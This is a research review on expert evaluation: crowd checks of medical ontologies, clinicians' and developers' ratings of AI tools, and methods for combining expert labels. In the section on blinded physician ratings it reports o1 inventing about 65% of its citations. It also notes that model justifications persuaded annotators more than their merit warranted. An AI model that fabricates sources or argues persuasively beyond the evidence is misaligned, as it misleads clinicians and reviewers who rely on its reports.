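A program called a reasoner can find contradictions in an ontology. Suppose the diabetes ontology also stated that no endocrine disorder is a disorder of the abdomen. Because the ontology classifies diabetes as both, the reasoner would report that no case of diabetes can exist. But the added statement is false, since a tumour of the adrenal glands is an endocrine disorder in the abdomen. Without that statement, the three entries are consistent. Consistency only means that all the statements could be true together, so an ontology can be consistent even if it states that every fish is a mammal.

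SNOMED CT's owner has more than 200 automated scripts for testing each release. Lee and colleagues describe them as mainly checking whether the files conform to the rules. Judging the medical content, such as whether diabetes belongs under abdominal disorders, requires someone who knows medicine.

### Putting relations into plain sentences

Knowing medicine isn't always enough to check a medical ontology, because it is easy to read a formal relation as "is connected with" or "is usually". Another SNOMED CT error that Mortensen and colleagues mention is "Short Sleeper SubClassOf Brain Disorder". A doctor might accept this at a glance, because a brain disorder can make someone sleep too little. But the relation means that everyone who sleeps little has a brain disorder, which few doctors would accept.

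Wilkinson of the University of British Columbia helped run an experiment in which volunteers judged biomedical relations of this kind. Most did not understand the relations without training. The volunteers were not medical experts, so the experiment doesn't show how often doctors would misunderstand them. Mortensen and colleagues turned each relation into a sentence, such as "Microcephalus is a kind of Disorder of brain", and showed it with definitions of the terms. They didn't compare the sentences with the formal notation, so we don't know how much the wording helped.

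### The SNOMED CT study

Mortensen and colleagues' main test of this method, published in 2015, used 200 relations from the January 2013 version of SNOMED CT. They chose relations that were likely to be wrong and that linked concepts US hospitals often use. Software had derived these relations from other entries, and no editor had written them directly.

For each relation, 25 lay annotators decided whether the sentence was true or false and received 2 cents each. A statistical model combined their answers, estimating how reliable each person was and how hard each question was. Experts judged the same 200 relations in an online survey, and their consensus served as the ground truth.

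The crowd identified 39 errors, or 20% of the relations. Agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6, both between two experts and between the crowd and an expert. At that level, if two experts each reject 20% of the relations, the second will reject about two-thirds of those the first rejected (0.20 + 0.59 × 0.80 = 0.67). The crowd's mean AUC was 0.83 (guessing gives 0.5), about the same as a single expert's. The crowd cost $0.50 per relation ($100 in total) and the experts $2.00 ($400 in total).

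The researchers looked for relations that were likely to be wrong, so the 20% is not an error rate for SNOMED CT as a whole. In *Scalable quality assurance for large SNOMED CT hierarchies*, three experts reviewed 300 concepts and agreed that 87 contained errors. That proportion is not an overall error rate either, because the study was testing a way to find groups of concepts with unusually many errors.

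### The same method on the Gene Ontology

The crowd did much worse on the Gene Ontology, which biologists use to describe what genes do and where in the cell they do it. Five experts, all of whom co-wrote the study, judged 200 relations. They then saw one another's anonymous answers and comments on the disputed relations and could change their minds. All five agreed on 124 relations in the first round and on another 32 after the second. Four of the five agreed on a further 25, and Mortensen and colleagues dropped the remaining 19.

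The experts found 16 errors. The researchers tried eight combinations of platform, pay and worker screening, and the crowd's AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.73. Choosing the best of the eight after seeing the results would overstate the crowd's performance.

The 16 errors stem from about three mistakes. Nine concern what counts as an acid, such as the entry that classifies a cell's response to nitrate as a kind of response to acid, and five concern metals. Lay annotators who think of nitrate as an acid will probably each miss several errors, which limits how much collecting 25 votes can help. The experts considered neither definition useful for 114 of the 181 relations they settled.

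Mortensen and colleagues also suspect that the lay annotators found less on the web about Gene Ontology terms than about SNOMED CT terms. A typical Gene Ontology term returned 450,000 Google results, compared with 723,500 for SNOMED CT. But exact-phrase searches returned more for the Gene Ontology, 6,125 results against 780, which the researchers attribute to SNOMED CT's unnatural official names. They recommend giving the crowd the easy relations and leaving the rest to experts.

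The Gene Ontology's editors had independently corrected the errors about acids, which supports the panel's verdict on nine of the 16 errors.

### Finding what is missing

Missing relations are harder for reviewers to catch than false statements because there is nothing to mark. Researchers therefore use software to suggest missing relations, for instance by comparing concept names, and ask experts whether the suggestions are right. In *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations*, 118 of 150 suggestions for SNOMED CT were valid. An earlier study that Hao and colleagues describe produced 3,228 suggestions, and an expert confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100. At that rate, nearly 2,900 of the suggestions would be correct, though this doesn't measure how many missing relations the software failed to suggest.

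These figures come from very few experts. Hao and colleagues collected 812 missing relations from six earlier studies, three of which used a single physician and three of which used two experts. One physician confirmed all 67 of the wrong relations the study started from. The September 2023 version of SNOMED CT already included 368 of the 812 missing relations, which gives the experts' judgments some outside support. The rest may be mistakes by the experts, or the maintainers may not have added them yet.

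Whether a concept counts as missing depends on what the ontology is for. In *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models* (2026), specialists graded ontologies built by language models against what an elementary school student should learn about the topic. By that standard, an ontology of the heart could be complete without most of what a cardiologist would need.

An ontology can also contain concepts that don't belong in it. For *Toward clearer recognition and easier usefulness*, clinicians in a neurosurgery department reviewed an ontology of diseases caused by clogged arteries to the brain. They judged whether each concept fell within the subject and whether its Chinese and English terms meant the same thing, while software looked for misplaced duplicates and terms in the wrong language. When two clinicians disagreed, a third decided, and a fourth stepped in if the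 third was unsure. If the first two had both wrongly accepted a term, no one else would have reviewed it under this procedure.

### Competency questions

Developers can state an ontology's purpose as competency questions. *A Comparative Study of Competency Question Elicitation Methods from Ontology Requirements* (2025) describes these as requirements written as ordinary questions, which help domain experts and ontology engineers understand each other. To test the ontology against a question, an engineer rewrites the question as a formal query and checks whether the ontology returns the expected answer, which a domain expert has to supply.

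The diabetes ontology would correctly answer "Is diabetes an endocrine disorder?" despite its false entry. Asking "Which disorders affect the abdomen?" would reveal the error, because the answer would wrongly include diabetes, but experts might not think to ask that question.

Competency questions, which are used to check what an ontology can answer, can be unclear. *When CQs Go Wrong* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 19 ontology engineers decided whether ontologies could answer such questions, over 20 tasks. In the question "Which resources mention an organ builder?", "resources" meant documents, but some participants searched the ontology for something financial, possibly because similar words in several European languages can refer to money. Participants complained about all four questions with the worst readability scores, but readability scores had no statistically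 significant relation to whether participants answered correctly.

For some tasks, the engineers could see a language model's suggestion. They did better when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than they had without help.

### Ontologies that language models draft

Language models now write parts of ontologies too, but their drafts can pass the competency questions and still need revision. In *OntoExtend*, Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2026) deleted classes from two existing ontologies, one from an EU project on reusing materials and one from the manufacturer Bosch. They then wrote 39 competency questions about the missing content and had a model fill the gaps. The new pieces passed every functional test, yet ontology engineers still wanted minor to moderate revisions. Ontology engineers can recognise a badly built ontology but might miss a false statement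 about manufacturing.

In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed 429 relations between concepts in scientific fields such as machine learning and microscopy. Reviewers accepted 192 of 227 relations within a field (85%) and 152 of 202 between fields (75%), so they rejected about one in five overall. There were only two reviewers, and the second checked 274 of the relations. The researchers considered the two reviewers' agreement good enough to treat the first reviewer's verdicts as representative. Only one person checked the 155 relations in microscopy.

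*Scientific knowledge graph and ontology generation using open large language models* had models build an ontology and a knowledge graph (a network of facts about a subject). Here too, two experts judged the results. They accepted an average of 64.5% of the "is a kind of" relations they sampled. They saw no clear pattern in the errors, but noticed that some terms lost their meaning outside their original context and that similar concepts appeared in several places.

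The gap between 64.5% and 80% could come from the models, the subjects or the types of relation, or one pair of reviewers may have been stricter. Two reviewers per study are too few to tell. But 64.5% is too low for an ontology that programs will reason with. If errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on three such relations will have all three correct only 27% of the time (0.645³).

*Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a language model achieved an F1 of 0.97 on a task where the human benchmark was 0.68, which appears to favour the model over people. The researchers examined the remaining disagreements because they suspected that some were human oversights. Annotators had earlier needed four-minute discussions to reach consensus, but they agreed immediately when they could read the model's written reasons.

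The reasons may have been good, or they may have been merely persuasive, as the wrong suggestions were to the 19 ontology engineers. In the study of GPT-4o's 429 relations, the model's justifications were less useful than their fluent wording made them seem. Experts who check a model's ontology should therefore record their own judgment of each relation before they read the model's argument for it.

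## What do experts' ratings of the AI tools they use tell us?

Many professionals now use AI tools in their daily work, and developers ask them whether the tools help. Studies of these users often conflate four measures. Satisfaction is whether users like the tool, and perceived quality is whether they think it gives good answers or improves their work. Measured quality is whether someone else who checks the work finds that it has improved. The fourth is the effect on the people the work is for, such as patients. A tool can do well on some of these measures and make no difference on others.

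### A clinical tool with outcome data

Penda Health's primary care clinics in Kenya use AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It compares a clinician's notes with national guidelines during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red alert. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), every clinician surveyed about the tool said it improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Clinicians who had it also made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

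A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tracked outcomes for 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, the mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care. About half of the officers had the tool. According to epocrates, blinded reviewers found that these officers kept more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and planned treatment better. But ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not.

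The trial could have missed a modest benefit. With about 4,800 patients in each group, the tool could plausibly have changed the failure rate by anything from a 0.4 percentage point decrease to a 0.8 point increase. A trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a tool that prevents one failure in ten. It would need even more to account for patients of the same clinician tending to have similar results.

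Two weeks may also be too short to reveal some missed diagnoses. Michigan Public (2026) quotes Njeri, a Kenyan clinician who says the tool helped her catch a child's illness she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. If Njeri had sent the child home and nothing had gone wrong for 14 days, a trial like this one would not have counted the missed diagnosis as a failure.

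### Rating answers with and without knowing the source

Users usually know which product they are rating, and their opinion of it may affect the score. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviews 142 evaluations, only 41 of which reported blinding the raters. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), the same physicians rated answers with and without blinding.

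Five physicians at an Israeli hospital each chose five difficult decisions about their own patients. They put each one to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that cites medical literature, and rated the final answers. Each physician then submitted five new dilemmas and received four answers to each, without knowing the sources. Three answers came from the same three tools, and a person had written the fourth without AI. All four had a similar layout, length and style to make the author harder to identify.

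The models' answers got a median score of 4 out of 5 in both stages, with 75 ratings in each (p = 0.90). The dilemmas and the people questioning the models also changed between stages, so the matching medians don't prove that blinding makes no difference. If physicians favoured answers they had obtained themselves, but the researchers wrote better prompts, the two effects could have cancelled out. The overall score also combined questions about satisfaction (whether an answer met expectations or saved time) with questions about perceived quality (whether it was reliable).

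In the blinded stage, the physicians rated the human answers higher than the models' for reliability, new information and clarity, although both sets of answers had an overall median rating of 4. These three differences had p-values between 0.010 and 0.042, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight questions.

The physicians' scores also didn't reflect a serious fault, invented citations. About 65% of o1's citations were to works that don't exist and OpenEvidence invented none, yet the physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suspect automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. The physicians may not have looked up the references. An answer with an invented reference can still be good medical advice, but the study did not check whether the advice was right.

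### Two evaluations with opposite results

Two evaluations from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether OpenEvidence is better than general-purpose models. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, found the reverse. The table draws on Feng and colleagues' paper and on Spichak's news article about the dispute, *Generalist Versus Specialist*.

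| | Feng and colleagues | NYU Langone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 620 from OpenEvidence users; 187 from HealthBench | 100 from users of an organisation's ChatGPT; others from HealthBench and MedQA |
| Graders | 149 physicians in 36 states, matched to each question's specialty | 12 physicians at one institution for the 100 questions; three AI models for the others |
| Physicians' task | Compare two answers | Score each answer separately against a rubric |
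| Physicians' criteria | Accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability, completeness | Correctness, clarity, completeness, safety |
| General models | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Ties to vendors | OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians | OpenEvidence alleges that the researchers had wanted its software for a competing product |

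Feng and colleagues report win differences, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. OpenEvidence's win difference ranged from 25 points for accuracy to 39 for source quality. A system can have a win difference this large without winning most of its comparisons. On accuracy, for example, OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and lost in 15%, and physicians rated the two about equal in the other 40%.

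The choice of questions probably explains part of the split. In each study, the real clinical questions came from users of the kind of tool that won. Spichak quotes the physician Adam Rodman, who uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for tricky cases. If other doctors do the same, each set of questions would suit the kind of tool its users had chosen.

But both teams also used HealthBench questions, and their results still differed. On these questions, OpenEvidence's lead for accuracy shrank to 14 points in Feng and colleagues' study, whereas the general models scored higher than OpenEvidence in the NYU study. The NYU team used AI graders for that part, but this alone is unlikely to have reversed the result, because when Feng and colleagues had three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models also generally ranked OpenEvidence first,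 though they ranked the others differently.

The remaining possible explanations are differences in scoring method and product version. Under a HealthBench rubric, answers earn credit for points that the rubric's author listed in advance, while a physician comparing two answers can prefer one for any reason. OpenEvidence may also have improved between the two studies. The NYU team first submitted its paper in December 2025, and Feng and colleagues tested the version available in June 2026.

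Feng and colleagues' graders may have been unusually fond of OpenEvidence. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians whom the company emailed completed the survey, and about half of the respondents had an OpenEvidence account. OpenEvidence's lead for accuracy was 34 points among account holders and 23 among the others, so familiarity may have enlarged the lead but doesn't explain all of it.

The physicians also worked quickly, taking a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers on five criteria, which is rarely long enough to check a claim. In the main analysis, they saw no citations and could judge source quality only from the sources mentioned in the text, yet OpenEvidence had its biggest lead there. Physicians agreed 74% to 77% of the time, but Feng and colleagues counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one step on a five-point scale. Weighted kappa was only 0.09 for verifiability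 and 0.23 to 0.38 for the other criteria.

Both studies have links to vendors, which is a reason for caution. OpenEvidence says that the NYU researchers asked for access to its software to power their own medical AI, and that their paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann of NYU stands by the study and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules required. Feng and colleagues do not work for OpenEvidence, and their statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. But a company can still influence a study by recruiting the graders, even if the analysis is sound.

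Researchers could test the effect of the scoring method fairly easily, because Feng and colleagues have published their questions and answers and the NYU team has published its rubric. If physicians applied that rubric to those answers and the general models scored higher, the scoring method would explain much of the split.

Even a perfect comparison of this kind might not distinguish between the best models. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians evaluated models' analyses of clinical cases. Models with higher benchmark scores seemed more capable to the physicians, but the gains in perceived capability shrank as the scores rose. Perhaps the physicians couldn't see the remaining differences, or the differences didn't matter for these cases.

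### Developers who felt faster

In software, researchers can test users' impressions of AI tools by timing their work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

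| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' impression afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, when it had raised it to 119. They were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, and the measured slowdown was calculated from the times they reported for each task. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't compare the two times.

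Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. But Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

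The slowdown was specific to early-2025 tools and to people who knew large, complex projects very well. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the original trial. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI changed completion time by −18% for the returning developers (−38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%).

METR believes the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most, and METR is changing the design.

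Asking people directly avoids this problem but brings back the earlier one. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Both estimates can be true. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but the dashboard may matter so little to the project that they would never have spent a day on it.

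METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### What users know and what they can't see

Users still know things that an outside grader can't learn from the finished work. The developers in METR's first trial said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, and most reported making major changes to its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

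Users can also tell whether a tool fits into their working day. An early version of AI Consult gave feedback only if the clinician clicked a button during the visit and chose what to ask about, which is easy to forget when other patients are waiting. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician interviewed by Spichak, gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general models, but says that following every recommendation for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources". A grader using a rubric that rewards completeness might give the same recommendations full marks.

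Blinded graders can have more of this context if they meet the patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading a language model's feedback. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

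The effect on patients is much harder for a user to see. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial had an average of 94 patients each in just under three months. At a failure rate of 2%, that would be about two failures per clinician. If the tool had prevented one failure in ten, more than four in five clinicians would have had no prevented failure to notice. The rest would have seen only a patient who recovered, as nearly all of their other patients did.

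## How should several experts' judgements be collected and combined?

One expert's judgement is often too unreliable to serve as ground truth, so developers usually collect several. How much the extra judgements add depends on the experts' instructions and on the method used to combine their labels.

### Guidelines and pilots

Suppose a developer wants five physicians to judge whether a chatbot's answers send emergency patients to hospital quickly enough. The developer drafts guidelines, has all five label the same set of about 30 answers without conferring, measures their agreement, and discusses the disagreements with them. Some disagreements are mistakes, while others expose a gap in the guidelines, such as the lack of a rule for answers that recommend hospital "if it gets worse". After adding a rule, the developer tests the new guidelines on fresh answers, because physicians who have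 just discussed the first 30 will agree about those regardless of the guidelines. When revisions stop helping, the physicians label the real data, again without conferring, and the developer combines their labels.

Many research teams seem to skip some of this. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, collected 3,233 papers from three leading language technology conferences. Of the 677 that involved human evaluation, only 30% released their guidelines, and 77% of the 227 sets they released had at least one flaw. The most common flaws were a vague task definition and a rating scale that didn't explain what each point meant.

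Not all of these flaws would spoil the labels. Ruan and colleagues counted it as a flaw if guidelines ignored privacy or assumed background knowledge, but assuming background knowledge is reasonable when the annotators are domain experts. Four college students looked for the flaws, with two checking each set of guidelines and a third settling disagreements. Their kappa of 0.72 is respectable, but the researchers reviewed each day's work and made students redo batches with an accuracy below 80%, which probably raised it. On the other hand, the 70% of papers that released nothing may have had worse guidelines, or none.

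### Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote, which treats every rater as equally good. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and the first says A while the others say B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand and the raters make errors independently, the two possibilities compare as follows:

- If A is correct, the first rater is right and the others are wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
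- If B is correct, the first rater is wrong and the others are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The chance that A is correct is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, although B won the vote. Over many items, the majority of these three raters would be right 79% of the time, which is less often than the first rater alone. It would take six weaker raters, all agreeing, to outweigh the strong one.

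A developer rarely knows in advance who the strong rater is. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate it in 1979, which works without any ground truth:

1. Take the majority label for each item as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate from those labels how often each rater makes each kind of error.
3. Recalculate the probability of every label for every item, giving accurate raters more weight.
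4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Because the model estimates each kind of error separately, it can account for a pathologist who often labels benign tissue as atypia but rarely labels atypia as benign. It then gives that pathologist's "benign" labels more weight than their "atypia" labels.

It may seem odd that anyone can measure accuracy without knowing the right answers. The information comes from how often the raters agree. In the simple case of two equally common labels, with each rater equally accurate on both, raters with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree at a rate of

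a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

In the example, the strong rater agrees with each of the two weak raters 58% of the time, and the weak raters agree with each other 52% of the time. If all three raters do better than guessing, the only accuracies that produce these agreement rates are 90% for the strong rater and 60% for each weak rater.

This works only if the raters' errors are independent among items with the same correct answer. Experts who trained together may badly violate this assumption. Suppose the two weaker raters learned the same habits at the same hospital and now give the same label 90% of the time. Each is still right only 60% of the time and agrees with the strong rater 58% of the time. From these figures, the same equations give an estimated accuracy of about 95% for each weak rater and about 59% for the strong one. When the pair outvotes the strong rater, the model assigns a probability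 above 99% to the pair's label, but the strong rater actually has an 85% chance of being right.

A developer can guard against this by mixing in items with known answers, such as biopsies from patients whose later history settled the diagnosis, and using them to estimate each rater's accuracy. A hundred such items would be enough to estimate a true accuracy of 90% to within about 6 percentage points.

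### Adjudication

Voting also leaves out the experts' reasons. If one of three graders has spotted a tiny haemorrhage in a photograph of a retina, the other two may change their minds once they know where to look, but a vote would overrule the one who saw it.

In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018), retinal specialists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The majority vote of three ophthalmologists caught only 84% of the cases of moderate or worse disease that the consensus identified. If the majority vote had been the ground truth, a model that correctly flagged the other 16% would have been marked wrong on those cases.

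The team also used a small set of adjudicated grades to tune its own model. Together with sharper images, this raised the model's AUC for moderate or worse disease from 0.934 to 0.986, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the better labels.

When experts discuss a case, the most senior or most stubborn person may win the argument. Once they have conferred, their agreement no longer measures how reliable they were separately, so the labels from before the discussion are worth keeping. A consensus on photographs also can't correct an error that the whole panel shares, such as the retinal specialists' reliance on hard exudates.

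### Discussion and confidence in TASTE

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how discussion affects agreement among experts when there is no outcome to check their judgements against. To find out whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, they needed expert judgements that other experts would share.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. On the rubric, a 1 was a typical language model's idea, a 3 was what a junior research fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 was worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. Four researchers independently scored each set of three proposals and stated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

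Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion. The table shows how often they agreed when choosing between two proposals for the same question, where guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
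| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

The main result, a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, did not come from discussion alone. Across all preferences, agreement was no higher after discussion than before. Only researchers who were still strongly confident after talking agreed with the other pair clearly more often than chance. They supplied just 65 of the 353 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be 57% or 79% rather than 68%.

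Discussion between researchers seems to have helped in a way that averaging their scores did not. When the team averaged the strongly confident researchers' first scores with their partners' first scores, agreement was 57%, no better than without averaging. The recordings suggest a reason. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by cause, and 17% arose because somebody had misread the proposal, 9% because somebody didn't know of earlier work, and 6% because both researchers found the text confusing. A partner can quickly clear up many of these. Conversation is less likely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how a technique would turn out, or the 21% that came from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

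### From 68% to 77%, and the models' scores

Baig and colleagues turned the scores into a test of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart after discussion. The team also paired proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more pairs, and limited each proposal to ten appearances.

Researchers from the other discussion pairs agreed with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate is rough because often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each from someone who had scored it and compared the two. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs of proposals where one outside researcher had scored both. Leaving out the four proposals that appeared most often lowered the main estimate to about 70%.

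The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, chose the test's answer 60% of the time. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so only Fable 5 was measurably above chance, and only narrowly.

The models erred partly because they rewarded proposals for answering the question closely, which the rubric told judges not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs written for different questions and 31% of pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 same-question pairs. The choices of five leading models also hardly depended on novelty, although the models could say which of two proposals was more novel. Their verdicts on novelty correlated with the researchers' choices at 0.36 to 0.51.

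On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements while the models could not. One author conceded that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

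### What filtering leaves out

The 77% applies to proposals that at least one confident researcher considered far apart, and most proposals were not. Nearly three quarters of all scores were a 2 or a 3, and two scores drawn at random differ by two or more points only about a quarter of the time. A research manager choosing between two decent proposals usually faces the kind of comparison that the filter removed, and on those the researchers' agreement was close to chance. A model could therefore score 77% on the test and be no help with that choice.

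Filtering by confidence also gives some experts more weight than others. All 92 answers came from six of the ten researchers, and one researcher supplied 38. Confident people are not always right, and a model whose answers differ from that researcher's taste will score badly even if the answers are sound. The outside agreement of 77% is somewhat reassuring, but those researchers came from the same two organisations and may share the same blind spots.

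Scoring by results avoids the problem where results are available. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts design and interpret a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given score. The best expert attempt on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is compatible with the models' poor scores on TASTE, because designing successive experiments is a different skill from choosing a written proposal. But it means that a low score for agreeing with researchers is weak evidence of poor research judgement in general.

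### Averaging scores

For numerical scores, the usual way to combine experts is to take the mean. If a single rater's reliability (ICC) is r, and the raters are interchangeable with independent errors, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is why averaging three experts' scores for the mental-health answers raised the ICC for ethical disclaimers only from 0.087 to 0.223. The formula also works backwards, which is useful because many papers report only the reliability of the mean:

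r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, had five senior specialists score reports on 60 real outpatient cases. Sixteen language models and 60 practising physicians had written the reports, and the specialists scored them without knowing which came from a model. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the mean of the five scores was 0.94 for the Western diagnosis and 0.748 for the instructions on how to take the medicine. These values imply ICCs of about 0.76 and 0.37 for one specialist, so a hospital that repeated the study with a single rater would get fairly reliable scores for diagnoses and unreliable ones for instructions. To reach a reliability of 0.9, it would need three raters for the diagnoses and sixteen for the instructions.

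These figures also depend on how much the work being scored varies in quality. For prescriptions, the ICC was 0.903 on the models' reports and 0.668 on the physicians'. Xie and colleagues describe the ratings of the models as more consistent, which may be because the models' reports varied widely in quality rather than because the specialists rated them more carefully. One small model gave the same diagnosis in 42 of the 60 cases, including a case of kidney disease and one of breast cancer that had spread. Specialists can easily agree that such a report is worse than one from GPT-5, whereas the physicians' reports were probably closer in quality.

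Pooling the models' and physicians' reports can also inflate the ICC, because a gap between the groups counts as real variation. Several models outscored the physicians by more than a point on instructions. For the medicine instructions, the ICC was 0.645 among the models' reports and 0.643 among the physicians', but 0.748 overall. The 0.643 is the relevant figure for comparing one physician with another, and it implies an ICC of only about 0.26 for a single rater.

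The mean rating can have a high ICC even when the raters share the same errors. The specialists scored the best models above the physicians, yet some of the models' prescriptions included pangolin scales or other material from protected animals.

### Keeping the disagreement

A majority vote, an adjudicated label and a mean each give one answer per item without showing how much the experts disagreed. Suppose ten pathologists read two biopsies. All ten call the first benign, while six call the second benign and four call it atypia. A majority vote would label both benign. A developer who keeps the counts can train a model to report that cases like the second are doubtful, and a hospital can then send those cases to another pathologist.

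A patient either has further tests or doesn't, so the hospital eventually needs a single answer. It can choose that answer when it decides whether to test, by weighing the harm of each kind of error. If missing atypia is ten times as bad as an unnecessary test, testing is worthwhile whenever the chance of atypia is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A majority vote in effect sets that threshold at 50% for everyone who later uses the label.

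The share of pathologists who vote for atypia can differ from the chance of atypia, since they may lean the same way for a bad reason. The share is also a crude measure when there are few raters, as in HealthBench, where most cases had two. Disagreements caused by misreading the item aren't worth preserving.

Developers can combine the two approaches by letting experts correct their mistakes in discussion and then recording any remaining disagreements. In one TASTE discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal as a simple first step that others could build on. The researcher's partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another. The first researcher softened a little, but both kept their original rankings. If developers recorded only the winning proposal, a funder could not tell that the choice depended on how much weight to give novelty.

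## What does expert judgement cost, and when is it worth paying for?

Asking several experts to label the same case is expensive. If five physicians each spend ten minutes on a case at $180 an hour, their labels cost $150 before any discussion. A language model may label the same case for less than a cent, so developers need to know which cases justify the extra cost of experts.

### Advertised rates and what people earn

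Recruiters for AI training work offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120. The figures come from an October 2026 Bloomberg report, summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

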